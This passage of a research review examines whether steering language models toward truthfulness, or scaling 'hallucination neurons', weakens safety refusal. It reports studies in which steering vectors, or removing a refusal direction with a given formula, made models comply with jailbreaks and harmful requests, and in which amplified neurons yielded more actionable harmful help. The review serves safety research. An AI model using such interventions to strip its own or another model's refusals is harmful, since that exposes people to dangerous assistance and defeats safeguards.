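On Llama-3-8B, the strongest truthfulness steering raised attack success more than four times as much as random steering did on average, so a general disturbance of the model probably does not explain the whole effect. It could still explain much of it if the truthfulness vector was longer than the random ones. Mahmoud and colleagues do not report the truthfulness vector's length relative to the model's activations.

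Random vectors are also a weak control, because in Llama-3-8B's 4,096 dimensions their cosine similarity with the refusal direction is typically about 1/√4,096, or 0.016. A vector derived from any of the model's own behaviours is much more likely to overlap with refusal, so JSON and self-awareness steering are fairer comparisons. In Llama-2-7B, JSON steering had slightly less than half the effect of ITI, and self-awareness steering in Qwen2.5-14B had a larger effect than ITI had on any of the Llama-2 models.

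The most likely explanation is that strong steering disrupts refusals whatever its purpose, and that Mahmoud and colleagues' vector also points away from the refusal direction. Such overlap with refusal isn't specific to truth either. Li and colleagues found it in vectors for several unrelated traits and could predict much of the damage from the size of the overlap. Mahmoud and colleagues could have tested for it by reporting the cosine similarity between their vector and the refusal direction. No part of the effect can yet be attributed to truthfulness itself.

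Still, ITI, TruthX and the single direction work differently, and all three weakened refusals. The 2026 ICML conference version of *Steering Externalities* adds a truthfulness vector and reports that it erodes safety too. Perhaps truthfulness vectors usually point away from refusal because researchers build them from examples in which a good answer gives information. But the same version reports similar damage from a vector for better reasoning, so the effect may not be specific to truthfulness.

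The reverse experiment also counts against a simple trade-off between truthfulness and refusal. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction from a range of models, and the models' TruthfulQA scores generally fell. They should have risen if refusal held truthfulness back. Some TruthfulQA questions concern conspiracy theories and stereotypes, and safety training may help models reject false claims about these topics.

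### Improving truthfulness without weakening refusal

If crude steering causes the damage, gentler or more precise steering should avoid it. *SteeringSafety* offers some support for this. It tests five steering methods on three models and normally rejects any vector that changes the model's predictions on harmless instructions by more than a fixed amount. With two of the methods, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on questions drawn from Wikipedia improved by about 50% relative to its baseline, but Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-2.5-7B barely improved.

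*SteeringSafety* concludes that successful steering against hallucination generally has minimal side effects, although it also reports large swings in bias and political views. In one case, steering Llama-3.1-8B to stop contradicting the text it was given left it "partially jailbroken". That steering switched on only for prompts that resembled the training examples, and the set-up left out the check on harmless instructions. In a separate comparison, side effects more than doubled in most cases without this check. How strongly steering disturbs the model therefore seems to matter at least as much as the purpose of the steering.

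Researchers may also be able to repair a steering vector after building it, by removing the component that damages safety. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, designed such a repair so that it would not make the model refuse more harmless requests. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering raised the average attack success rate from 1.5% to 12.5%, and the repair lowered it to 2.3%. Removing only the standard refusal direction lowered the rate only to 10.8%, so that direction alone cannot account for the damage.

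Xiong and colleagues had some success with a simpler method, which was to include harmful prompts in the data they used to compute the compliance vector. The new vector made models less vulnerable than the original did and kept most of the original's usefulness. Mahmoud and colleagues also report a fine-tuning method that protects refusal while slightly improving truthfulness.

Li and Kasneci repaired vectors for self-awareness, power-seeking and willingness to accept correction, but not for truthfulness. Applying their method to a truthfulness vector would test the trade-off directly. If the repaired vector still made the model more truthful and the model refused as before, the two behaviours would be separable, and the trade-off would be a side effect of how researchers build these vectors. If every repair that restored refusals also removed the gain in truthfulness, that would be much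 stronger evidence for a shared pathway than the overlap between attention heads.

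## Neurons linked to both false answers and harmful compliance

A steering vector changes thousands of activations at once, so its side effects are hard to trace to any one part of the model. In *H-Neurons*, where they proposed over-compliance as the shared cause, Gao, Chen and colleagues instead looked for individual neurons that contribute more when a model gives a false answer. They then turned those neurons up and down to see whether the model also became more or less likely to follow harmful instructions.

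### Choosing the neurons

Besides attention heads, each layer of a language model contains a feed-forward network with thousands of neurons. Each neuron computes one number from the layer's activations, multiplies a fixed vector by that number, and adds the result to the feed-forward network's output. Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 of these neurons in each of its 32 layers, or 458,752 in all.

Gao and colleagues put questions from TriviaQA, a general-knowledge set, to each model ten times. They kept 1,000 questions that the model always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always answered wrongly, and left out those to which it replied "I don't know". GPT-4o marked the words that gave the answer, such as a name or a date, and for those words the researchers measured each neuron's contribution:

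contribution = length of the vector the neuron adds / length of the network's whole output

A neuron that adds a vector of length 0.2 to an output of length 10 contributes 0.02.

They then trained a classifier to separate false answers from correct ones. It multiplies each neuron's contribution by a weight and adds up the results, and a high total predicts a false answer. Training minimises this sum:

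classification error + λ × (sum of the absolute values of all weights)

The second term adds a penalty for every non-zero weight, so the classifier uses very few neurons. Gao and colleagues use the name H-Neurons for those with positive weights, which push the prediction towards "false". H-Neurons made up less than 0.1% of the neurons in each of the six models. The method selected about 160 in Mistral-7B but only about nine in Llama-3.1-8B, which has the same number of neurons.

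### Detection in six models

The table gives the percentage of responses that the classifier sorted correctly. The figures in brackets are for classifiers that used the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

| Model | Selected neurons per 100,000 | TriviaQA | NQ-Open (web questions) | BioASQ (biomedicine) | Invented entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 35 | 78.4 (61.7) | 71.5 (56.1) | 75.5 (59.4) | 91.1 (80.9) |
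| Mistral-Small-24B | 1 | 81.0 (61.1) | 71.3 (56.8) | 69.5 (52.8) | 86.6 (57.4) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 10 | 76.9 (62.0) | 70.7 (59.7) | 71.0 (56.0) | 71.9 (56.9) |
| Gemma-3-27B | 18 | 83.6 (65.2) | 68.6 (58.5) | 72.0 (61.8) | 95.9 (58.2) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 70.1 (56.1) | 63.3 (53.0) | 66.0 (52.9) | 43.1 (50.6) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1 | 82.7 (68.4) | 67.2 (58.9) | 74.3 (66.9) | 96.7 (69.6) |

The selected neurons did better than random ones in 23 of the 24 comparisons. The classifiers were trained only on TriviaQA, so their success on biomedical questions suggests that the signal is not limited to trivia.

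The exception is Llama-3.1-8B on invented entities, such as a medicine that does not exist. Its classifier scored 43.1%, below the 50.6% for random neurons. This model also had the lowest score on each of the other three sets. Results on invented entities are harder to interpret because the questions have no correct answer, and an acceptable reply has to reject the question or admit ignorance. On these questions, random neurons in Mistral-7B scored 80.9%, so detecting false replies in that model did not require a special set of neurons.

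### Turning the neurons up and down

To test for a causal effect, Gao and colleagues multiplied the activation of each selected neuron by a factor α between 0 and 3. At 0 the neuron is silent, at 1 it behaves normally, and at 3 it is three times as active. They measured compliance on four tasks:

- accepting a false premise, as in a question about a cat's feathers;
- answering from a document that contains fabricated information;
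- abandoning a correct answer after the user says it seems wrong;
- following harmful instructions, with 390 forbidden questions placed inside jailbreak prompts.

Compliance generally rose with α on all four tasks. The average slope was 3.03 for the three smaller models and 2.40 for the three larger ones. If these are percentage points per unit of α, raising α from 0 to 3 increased compliance by about nine points in the smaller models and seven in the larger ones.

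Not every curve rose steadily. Under user pressure, Gemma-3-4B first became more compliant and then less so. On false premises and jailbreaks, compliance in some models fell at intermediate strengths before rising again. Gao and colleagues suggest that strong amplification pushes a model's activations outside their normal range. The reported slopes are averages over all four tasks, so they do not show how steep the jailbreak curve is.

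Gao and colleagues compared their neurons with random ones for detection, but they did not scale random neurons on any of the four tasks. The missing comparison matters most for jailbreaks, because random steering vectors can also weaken refusals.

### The inference to over-compliance

Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons encode a general tendency to comply. Only the scaling experiment supports this conclusion, because the selection data could not have isolated such a tendency. The model had answered every question in both groups, so the classifier learned to distinguish wrong answers from right ones, with no examples of declining. In terms of the earlier decomposition of hallucination, the chance that the model answers anyway was fixed at 1, and the groups differed mainly in what the model knew.

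A classifier trained on such data should pick out neurons that track missing or mistaken knowledge, or a correlate of it, such as an unfamiliar name in the question. To find neurons for the tendency to answer, researchers would have to compare false answers with abstentions on questions where the model's knowledge is equally limited.

If the selected neurons track weak recall, amplifying them might make the model rely less on its memory and more on the prompt. It would then adopt the claims in a fabricated document, accept a false premise, and back down when a user doubts its answer. This would explain three of the four results without a general tendency to comply. It explains compliance with harmful instructions less easily, although many jailbreak prompts also supply a fictional setting for the model to follow.

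The document task is a doubtful measure of over-compliance for another reason. Gao and colleagues count the answer given in the document as a failure, but FaithEval, the benchmark the task comes from, counts it as correct.

More importantly, none of the four tasks measures how often a model invents an answer to an ordinary question, though the false-premise task comes closest. The experiment therefore covers only half of the test for a common cause.

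Gao and colleagues tested the model on TriviaQA with the neurons silenced, but they used the result to decide how many neurons to select. They chose the penalty λ that maximized the sum of the classifier's accuracy and this TriviaQA score, so good performance with the neurons silenced is partly a result of tuning. The procedure limits damage only from silencing the neurons. When they are amplified to three times their normal activity, some of the extra compliance could come from the model working less well.

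The neurons' origin also does not establish whether hallucination and jailbreak vulnerability share a cause. Gao and colleagues applied the same classifiers to the base models, which had received only initial training, and the classifiers still detected false answers better than chance. The neurons' weights also changed less during later training than those of most other neurons. These results show that the signal for false answers was present early, which fits Kalai and colleagues' account of hallucination, but they do not show that a tendency to comply was present that early. Models learn to refuse mainly in later training, so refusal probably depends largely on other parts of the network.

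### Detection, causal effect and unique localisation

A claim that hallucination is localised in particular neurons needs evidence that those neurons predict false answers, that they help cause them, and that other neurons do not have the same effect. Neurons that predict false answers may not cause them, just as a barometer predicts rain without causing it.

Cavus and colleagues examined them separately in two models with 4 billion parameters, Gemma 3 and its medical version, MedGemma. They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a false answer receives a higher score than a correct one, which is 0.5 for random guessing. Gemma's AUROC was 0.811 on TriviaQA, 0.974 on BioASQ and 0.628 on NQ-Open, and MedGemma showed the same pattern at slightly lower levels. Detection therefore replicated, using two to nine neurons for each model and dataset. Unlike the original study, Cavus and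 colleagues counted refusals as incorrect, so their "hallucinated" group could include abstentions.

The causal effect was small. Silencing nine neurons in Gemma lowered its accuracy on TriviaQA from 0.496 to 0.472, and doubling their activity lowered it to 0.490. Silencing random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 0.482, a fall of 1.4 points compared with 2.4 for the selected neurons. Cavus and colleagues report that the 2.4-point fall was statistically significant, but they compared the silenced model with the normal one, not with the random control. In MedGemma, silencing the selected neurons lowered accuracy on BioASQ by 0.9 points, while silencing random neurons raised it by 1.8 points.

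If the neurons caused hallucination, silencing them might be expected to improve accuracy, but accuracy fell. This could still fit over-compliance if the model began to abstain on questions it could have answered. Cavus and colleagues do not report abstentions separately, so their figures don't show whether this happened. They also did not test jailbreaks or check whether the interventions damaged the model's general abilities.

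Their evidence against unique localisation is stronger. The penalty that limits how many neurons the classifier uses makes its selection partly arbitrary when neurons behave alike. If two neurons always rise and fall together, a weight of 1 on the first incurs the same penalty as a weight of 0.5 on each, so small quirks in the data can decide which one the classifier keeps. Of the 22 neurons that Cavus and colleagues selected in Gemma across the three datasets, 19 had a correlation stronger than 0.7 with an unselected neuron.

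Selection was also only moderately stable. Cavus and colleagues repeated it on resampled data and divided the number of neurons that two selections shared by the number that appeared in either. The average was 0.47 for TriviaQA, 0.45 for NQ-Open and 0.69 for BioASQ. At 0.47, two selections of ten neurons would share six or seven. When they instead used a penalty that spreads weight across similar neurons, at most a quarter of the original selection remained among the top-ranked neurons.

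No neuron was selected for all three datasets. Only four neurons were selected for NQ-Open, which limited the possible overlap, but TriviaQA and BioASQ shared four. The signal transferred between datasets better than the individual neurons did, with a classifier trained on TriviaQA reaching an AUROC of 0.868 on BioASQ.

### Tests in other fields

Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, found that detection can fail to carry over from one field to another. They trained classifiers on five models in six fields, including law, finance and computer code. The average AUROC was 0.783 in the field a classifier was trained on and 0.563 in a different one. In one model, a classifier trained on code scored 0.210 on moral judgements, so the neurons that signalled an error in code signalled a correct answer in moral judgements.

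This does not directly contradict the transfer from trivia to biomedicine, because Vaddi and Vaddi used more varied tasks. They counted every wrong answer as a hallucination, including misjudging the sentiment of a financial text or missing a security flaw in code. Such mistakes may have little in common with inventing someone's birthday.

They also scaled the neurons' activity from 0 to 3 times its normal level in three models. Silencing the neurons changed the hallucination rate within a field by 0.19 percentage points, and tripling their activity changed it by 0.06 points. Neither change was statistically significant.

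*Readable but Not Controllable* (Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar result on medical questions by a different method. It ranked the neurons in a single layer of each of four models by how well each neuron separated false answers from correct ones. The best-ranked neurons beat random ones only in small sets, mainly below about 50 neurons, and the two performed equally well by about 300. In Llama-3.1-8B, 500 random neurons had an AUROC of 0.859, compared with 0.863 for the best classifier. The signal must be spread widely across the layer, since random samples can recover it so completely.

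Vankadaru and colleagues steered the selected neurons and found no significant advantage over the controls in any of 16 combinations of model and dataset. Some of these tests had fewer than 50 hallucinated answers and could have missed a real effect, but the larger tests showed no advantage either. The team intervened in only one layer at a time, so a coordinated change across several layers might still work.

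These results are evidence against the idea that the neurons cause factual errors. They are weaker evidence against the idea that they cause over-compliance. Many of the questions offered a fixed set of options, so a model that had become more willing to abstain would have had little chance to do so.

Strong detection without control also occurs with methods other than this way of selecting neurons. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026), a probe separated real entities from invented ones with no ranking errors, but interventions on hallucination failed.

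A few neurons can still strongly affect some kinds of compliance. *Perturbation Probing* (2026) reports that silencing ten neurons in Qwen3.5-2B cut the rate at which the model corrected false premises from 51.5% to zero on 200 questions from TruthfulQA. In a 4-billion-parameter model, the corresponding behaviour was spread across more neurons. So a few neurons could plausibly affect whether a small model accepts what a user tells it, even if they do not control how often it gets facts wrong.

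### A replication that tested jailbreaks

Only one follow-up appears to have tested safety. Hugo Nguyen's *We Scaled 38 Hallucination Neurons* describes a replication on Gemma-3-4B. The classifier selected 38 neurons and sorted 76.5% of the test responses correctly, almost exactly the figure Gao and colleagues reported for the same model.

Nguyen also ran the missing control, a comparison with random sets of neurons. On the task with fabricated documents, compliance was 64.2% with the 38 selected neurons silenced and 70.5% with their activity tripled. With eight random sets of 38 neurons, compliance stayed at about 66%, according to *Week 2*, a progress report from the same project. On false premises, scaling the selected neurons raised compliance by 4.8 points, while scaling three random sets had no clear effect.

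This is good evidence that the selected neurons in Gemma-3-4B have a specific effect on whether the model accepts false information from the prompt. But the effect is narrow, because on 862 of the 1,000 document questions, changing the strength did not change whether the model followed the document or resisted it.

The replication also supports the doubts about localisation. With a weaker penalty, the classifier used 219 neurons instead of 38 and its accuracy rose to 80.5%. A stricter penalty removed the neuron that had the largest weight in the original selection. Nguyen then tried internal features obtained with an autoencoder. These features detected false answers as well as the 38 neurons did, but scaling them barely changed compliance.

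Nguyen tested jailbreaks with 100 harmful requests in five prompt templates and at first limited each response to 256 tokens, as Gao and colleagues had done. Harmful compliance was 6.2 points higher when the neurons' activity was tripled than when they were silenced. With a limit of 5,000 tokens, compliance rose only from 30.4% to 33.4%, and the 95% confidence interval for the change ran from −1.2 to 7.2 points.

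The shorter limit had distorted the comparison because Gemma often wrote a long disclaimer condemning the request before giving the harmful content. The disclaimers were longest when the neurons were silenced, so the response was often cut off before the harmful part and the judge marked it as safe. Amplifying the neurons shortened the disclaimers, so more of the harmful content fell within the first 256 tokens. Gao and colleagues' jailbreak curve may contain the same error, at least for this model. The extent of the error for the other five models depends on whether they also put long disclaimers before harmful answers.

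The choice of judge mattered as well. The project's *Gemma 3 4B Results Ledger* reports how two versions of a more detailed judge scored the same responses:

| Neurons and measure | Change per unit of α, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Selected neurons, harmful responses, first judge | 2.30 | 0.99 to 3.58 |
| Selected neurons, harmful responses, second judge | 0.46 | −1.46 to 2.41 |
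| Selected neurons, substantial harmful help, second judge | 2.00 | 0.11 to 3.87 |
| One random set, second judge | −0.34 | −2.28 to 1.61 |

The first judge found a clear rise in the number of harmful responses. The second found no clear rise in that number, but did find more responses that gave substantial harmful help. That increase cannot yet be attributed to these particular neurons, because there was only one random set for comparison and its interval overlaps all the others.

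Nguyen interprets the results as showing that amplification makes harmful answers worse rather than more frequent. The share of responses that the first judge graded highly actionable rose from 3.8% to 14.0%. This escalation came from raising the neurons above their normal activity, whereas most of the increase in the number of harmful responses came from restoring silenced neurons to normal. Nguyen also checked whether the intervention simply pushed against the refusal direction, and found some overlap that depended almost entirely on the model's last layer.

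If this interpretation is right, the neurons affect how the model answers a harmful request more than whether it answers. That would be a weaker link than over-compliance, which predicts that the model would also refuse less often. A similar change on factual questions would make false answers sound more certain without making them more common. A hallucination rate that counts only right and wrong answers would not show this change.

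## Declining for lack of knowledge and declining for safety, inside the model

Gao and colleagues selected their neurons using questions the model had always answered, so their data provide little evidence about what happens when a model declines. Other researchers study declining directly by comparing a model's activations when it abstains for lack of knowledge with its activations when it refuses a harmful request. If both kinds of declining depend on one component, weakening that component should produce both false answers and help with harmful requests.

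### Recognising harm and refusing

In 2024 Arditi and colleagues computed a safety-refusal direction for each of 13 open chat models, the largest with 72 billion parameters. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests, and removing it made them comply with harmful ones. To remove a direction r of length 1, researchers subtract the part of each activation that lies along it:

new activation = old activation − (old activation · r) × r

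Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found a direction for harmfulness distinct from the refusal direction, which researchers had often assumed represented both. Steering along the harmfulness direction led models to interpret harmless instructions as harmful. Steering along the refusal direction tended to make them refuse without changing their judgement of the request. Zhao and colleagues also found that a model may internally judge an instruction harmless and still refuse it.

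The harmfulness and refusal directions roughly match the two factors in the earlier formula for jailbreak compliance, the chance that a model recognises harm and the chance that it then withholds help. *HARC* (2026) reports that jailbreaks suppress both directions before the model starts to answer. It also reports that fine-tuning models to tie the two directions together improved safety without reducing their general abilities.

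If declining for lack of knowledge and declining for safety share a component, it probably acts after the model has detected the unfamiliar name or the harmful request, because an unfamiliar name is not a sign of harm.

### Matched prompts

Test sets for abstention and for safety usually differ in topic and style, and a direction computed from them can pick up those differences. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, therefore built 213 sets of four closely matched prompts. In the example that guided the writing of these sets, each prompt asks how to find a phone number:

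- for a character in an invented novel, which the model cannot know;
- for a named resident of the user's apartment building, which would invade that person's privacy;
- for the Library of Congress, as an answerable control for the invented character;
- for the building's management office, as a harmless control for the resident.

Son and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, and a version of each that they had further trained to abstain and refuse. They kept a set of prompts only if all six models declined the unanswerable and the harmful ones and answered both controls.

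They computed an abstention direction from the differences between the unanswerable prompts and their controls, and a safety-refusal direction from the differences between the harmful prompts and their controls. The cosine similarity between the two directions peaked at 0.70 to 0.79, depending on the model, between a quarter and halfway through the layers. Two newer models, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, reached 0.78 and 0.72.

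Son and colleagues also report that the component common to both directions has a length of 0.92 to 0.95, when each full direction has a length of 1. This is not additional evidence, because the figure follows from the cosine similarity:

length of common component = √((1 + cosine similarity) / 2)

By this measure, even two directions at right angles would have a common component of 0.71.

The close matching may have made the directions more similar. In the phone-number example, both controls replace an individual with an institution, and the instructions for writing controls recommended public institutions in both cases. Each direction may therefore partly reflect the difference between an obscure or private target and a well-known public one. Son and colleagues checked for the effect of shared wording and found that the activations for the two declined prompts were less similar than those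 for the two controls. But they compared whole activations, while the directions come from differences between activations.

The unanswerable prompts also covered subjects such as fraud, malware and weapons, but with an invented target instead of a real one. A model may have declined some of them partly because they sounded dangerous, which would also make the two directions more similar.

### Unequal transfer and the two-stage account

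Son and colleagues next trained probes to tell the declined prompts from their controls. A probe trained only on safety refusal also identified the unanswerable prompts with 80% to 86% accuracy. A probe trained only on abstention identified the harmful prompts with 58% to 63% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers infer that safety refusal relies more on the shared component, while abstention relies more on its own signals.

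The difference could also arise because the abstention task is easier. On prompts like those they were trained on, the abstention probes were 95% to 96% accurate and the safety probes 82% to 86%. An invented name may be such a strong clue that the abstention probe learns little else, and that clue is useless for a harmful request about a real person. The safety probe has no clue that strong, so it may have to use more general signals that also work for abstention.

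Accuracy also depends on a probe's cut-off. If the activations for harmful prompts and their controls were all shifted to one side of the cut-off, the abstention probe could rank every harmful prompt above its control and still be right only half the time. AUROC does not depend on the cut-off, so it would show whether this had happened.

Son and colleagues propose a two-stage process, "commit-then-specify", in which a shared component first commits the model to declining and the last layers then specify the reason. In those layers, the common direction favoured words such as "sorry" and "regret". The difference between the abstention and safety directions separated "based" and "presently" from "illegal" and "privacy", respectively. Adding either direction generally made the models decline prompts they would otherwise have answered, although Gemma responded only weakly.

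This account explains the wording of a refusal better than the decision to refuse. Something has to activate the shared component, and an invented name and a private phone number are different triggers. Transfer between the probes is unequal from the early layers onwards, so the model probably has some information about the kind of problem well before the last layers. If separate detectors feed one component, they form a shared pathway. Son and colleagues also did not subtract either direction to test whether this would increase both false answers and harmful help.

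### The order of training

Son and colleagues trained their models on one dataset that teaches abstention and another that teaches refusing harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. They tried each dataset alone and both in sequence, in either order. The table gives their results for Llama-3-8B. The trivia questions come from TriviaQA, the harmful requests from AdvBench, and the harmless prompts from XSTest, which includes safe questions that sound dangerous.

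| Training | Trivia answered correctly | Trivia answered wrongly | Harmful requests refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.1% | 19.8% | 21.4% | 26.4% |
| Abstention only | 51.6% | 8.7% | 31.4% | 59.6% |
| Safety only | 48.5% | 19.2% | 64.8% | 12.4% |
| Abstention, then safety | 57.5% | 12.0% | 69.4% | 15.2% |
| Safety, then abstention | 42.2% | 8.3% | 95.4% | 74.8% |

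Abstention training alone cut false answers by more than half and raised refusals of harmful requests by ten percentage points. This is weak evidence for a common cause, because refusals of harmless prompts also more than doubled, so the model had mostly started to decline more of everything. Qwen changed in much the same way.

Gemma's results fit a common cause better. After abstention training, its false answers fell from 19.6% to 9.2%, it refused more harmful requests, and its refusals of harmless prompts fell from 82.8% to 68.6%. But before the training, Gemma refused XSTest's harmless prompts more often than the harmful ones, which it refused 78% of the time. That makes it an odd baseline for measuring better judgement.

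Safety training alone barely changed how often Llama gave false answers to trivia questions. The model abstained more often, but almost entirely on questions it would otherwise have answered correctly.

Llama refused far more harmless prompts when abstention training followed safety training (74.8%) than when the order was reversed (15.2%). Its score on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, was also lower, at 46.6 compared with 61.8. Son and colleagues suggest that safety training broadly suppresses answering when it comes first.

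A simpler explanation is that the last stage of training has the most influence. The safety data teach the model to answer harmless prompts that sound dangerous, so safety training can correct the excess caution that abstention training creates, but only if it comes afterward. The results for Llama and Qwen fit this explanation well. Gemma's fit less well, because it refused 79.6% of the harmless prompts after safety training alone but only 32.4% when abstention training came first.

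The figures for harmful requests call for some caution. Son and colleagues found that the original Llama-3-8B refused 21.4% of the AdvBench requests, whereas Mahmoud and colleagues found that the same model gave unsafe responses to 0.8%. The two teams must have scored the responses very differently. Son and colleagues also did not train a comparison model on the same amount of unrelated data, so further training of any kind could have caused some of the changes.

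The order of training barely changed the probe results. In all three model families, the gap between the two directions of transfer stayed between 0.22 and 0.27, whichever dataset came last. A model that refuses 15% of harmless prompts and one that refuses 75% can therefore have almost the same gap, so the gap is little help in predicting how a model will behave.

### An abstention direction from harmless questions

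Lim and colleagues avoided the problem of sensitive topics by computing their abstention direction only from harmless questions, which asked for information missing from a passage, posed unsolvable mathematics problems, or had false premises. The directions from these three kinds of question had cosine similarities with one another of only 0.24 to 0.57, so abstention does not seem to be a single thing inside these models. Their largest shared component accounted for 55% to 67% of their total squared length, compared with 33% if the three had been at right angles.

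Adding this component to Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B made them abstain on 78% to 100% of answerable questions from the three original sets. On TriviaQA, which Lim and colleagues had not used to compute the direction, the models abstained on 88% to 93%. A random vector of the same length never raised the abstention rate above 13%.

Adding the safety-refusal direction also made the models decline, but in different words. Lim and colleagues asked Llama who had children with both Julius Caesar and Mark Antony. It replied that there was no record of any famous historical figure who had when steered toward abstention, and that it could not provide information on that when steered toward safety refusal. Across the three models, 87% to 96% of responses under abstention steering used the language of missing knowledge or false premises, and at least 96% of those under safety steering used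 the language of safety.

In the Caesar example, the correct answer is Cleopatra, so Llama's denial is false. The judge still counts it as abstention, because it counts any rejection of a question's premise, whether or not the premise is false. With abstention steering, Qwen gave 180 responses that both abstained and offered an answer, and 173 of them rejected the premise. A higher abstention rate on this measure therefore does not mean fewer hallucinations.

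The cosine similarity between the abstention and safety-refusal directions was 0.25 in Llama and 0.68 in Gemma, with Qwen in between. Lim and colleagues computed the safety-refusal direction from harmful requests in one dataset and ordinary instructions in another, so that direction may also reflect differences in topic and style between the datasets.

### Reversing the abstention direction

When Lim and colleagues subtracted the abstention direction in five models, including two older ones, abstention on unanswerable questions fell from 100% to between 7% and 22%, and the models gave direct answers to 78% to 92% of the questions. A random vector lowered abstention only to between 58% and 82%. Because the questions had false premises, no solution or too little information, most of the direct answers must have been unfounded.

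Subtracting the same direction also broke safety refusal. The table shows results for 100 harmful requests per model. "Answered" means that the model did not refuse and wrote coherent text, and "harmful" means that a separate classifier labeled the content harmful.

| Intervention | Llama-3.1-8B answered / harmful | Qwen3.5-9B answered / harmful | Gemma-3-12B answered / harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
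| None | 5% / 3% | 1% / 0% | 4% / 0% |
| Random vector | 7% / 2% | 1% / 0% | 9% / 6% |
| Abstention direction subtracted | 88% / 84% | 72% / 36% | 100% / 94% |
| Same, with the safety overlap removed | 87% / 78% | 40% / 12% | 42% / 32% |
| Safety-refusal direction subtracted | 84% / 77% | 98% / 83% | 76% / 65% |

Nearly all the answers from Llama and Gemma were harmful, but only half of Qwen's were, because Qwen often treated the request as something benign and answered that. Counting broken refusals instead of harmful answers would make Qwen look twice as vulnerable.

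This is the clearest evidence so far that one intervention can increase both failures in the same model. Strong steering can break refusals whatever behaviour it targets, but the random vectors barely affected safety refusal here. A vector for an unrelated behaviour would have been a stricter control.

Lim and colleagues tested whether the effect came from the overlap between the two directions. They removed the part of the abstention direction that lay along the safety-refusal direction, then rescaled the remainder to the abstention direction's original length. This greatly weakened the effect in Qwen and Gemma but not in Llama.

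Geometry explains some of the difference. If two directions have a cosine similarity of c, removing their overlap from one of them leaves a direction whose cosine similarity to the original is √(1 − c²). This value is 0.97 for Llama, so its direction barely changed. Gemma's direction changed more, with a value of 0.73.

However, the size of the overlap cannot be the whole explanation, because removing a similarly small overlap had a much larger effect in one model than in another. In Gemma-2-9B, where the similarity was 0.30, removing the overlap lowered the share of harmful requests answered from 89% to 43%. In Tulu-3, built on the same base as Llama-3.1-8B, the similarity was 0.32, and the share fell only from 91% to 79%.

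The abstention direction may also represent something broader than missing knowledge. When Lim and colleagues added it during small talk, abstentions rose from 8–14% of replies to 64–90%. Llama responded to "Hey man, what's up?" by saying that there was no prior conversation or context. If the direction controls a general readiness to respond, it is less surprising that reversing it also breaks safety refusal.

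General readiness to respond is close to what the over-compliance hypothesis describes. But Lim and colleagues produced the failures by pushing activations far from their usual values. In Llama and Qwen, the steering vector was 65% as long as a typical activation at that layer. The result therefore does not show that ordinary guesses and jailbreaks arise in the same way.

### Why the studies disagree

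*Two Refusals or One?* (Aaliyan, 2026) concludes that abstention and safety refusal do not depend on the same dominant direction. In Llama-3.1-8B, the cosine similarity between the two directions averaged 0.05 across the layers and never exceeded 0.18. Removing the safety-refusal direction in the most effective setting cut safety refusals from 98% to 16%, but the change in abstention, from 82% to 88%, was not statistically significant.

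This is a dissociation between the two kinds of declining, but Aaliyan established it only one way. Removing the abstention direction had only a weak effect, even though a probe could detect abstention from the activations with perfect accuracy. So the experiment could not show what would happen to safety refusal if abstention collapsed.

The main experiments in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* use Qwen3-4B, a small model that can write out its reasoning before it answers. The prompts come in pairs that differ only in the part that should make the model decline, such as an invented novel in place of a real one, or a harmful task in place of an everyday one. The similarity between the abstention and safety-refusal directions was also low, at 0.19 in the layers where each direction had the most effect. But steering along either direction changed how often the model declined for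 the other reason. A single run with random vectors had no clear effect.

In one example, the model was asked who played an invented character in a real film. Without steering, it noted in its reasoning that it did not recall the character. With the safety-refusal direction subtracted, it called her one of the main characters in its reasoning and made up an actress. Weakening safety refusal produced a hallucination here, but the paper counts only abstentions, not how many of the resulting answers were false.

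| Study | Prompts that call for abstention | Cosine similarity | Effect across the two behaviours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Son and colleagues | Invented targets, often in sensitive requests | 0.70 to 0.79 | Adding either direction generally increased declining |
| Lim and colleagues | Missing evidence, unsolvable problems, false premises | 0.25 to 0.68 | Subtracting the abstention direction broke safety refusal |
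| *Abstention Direction* | Invented entities in ordinary questions | 0.19 | Steering along either direction affected the other behaviour |
| Aaliyan | Questions beyond the model's knowledge | 0.05 on average, 0.18 at most | Removing the safety-refusal direction left abstention intact |

Some of the variation in similarity probably comes from the prompts. Son and colleagues, who found the highest values, used the same templates and topics for their unanswerable questions and harmful requests. *Abstention Direction* also matched each prompt with a control, but took its unanswerable questions from trivia and its harmful requests from a safety dataset. It reported a similarity of 0.19, although it also used a different model.

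The choice of layer also matters. Son and colleagues reported the layer with the highest similarity, Lim and colleagues used the layer where abstention steering worked best, and *Abstention Direction* compared directions from two different layers.

In Gemma-2-9B, Son and colleagues found a similarity of 0.71, Lim and colleagues 0.30 and Aaliyan 0.12, so the choice of model cannot account for all of the disagreement. The studies agree more closely on some other models. In Gemma-3-12B, Son and colleagues found 0.72 and Lim and colleagues 0.68. In Llama-3.1-8B, Lim and colleagues found 0.25 and Aaliyan at most 0.18, so for that model their conclusions differ more than their similarity measurements.

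Their interventions also differed. Aaliyan removed a direction, while Lim and colleagues subtracted a large multiple of a direction. If an activation has a component of 2 along a direction, removal brings the component to 0, but subtracting 5 brings it to −3. Subtraction can therefore push a model into a state that removal never reaches. This difference may also explain why subtracting the safety-refusal direction reduced abstention in *Abstention Direction*, while removing it did not for Aaliyan.

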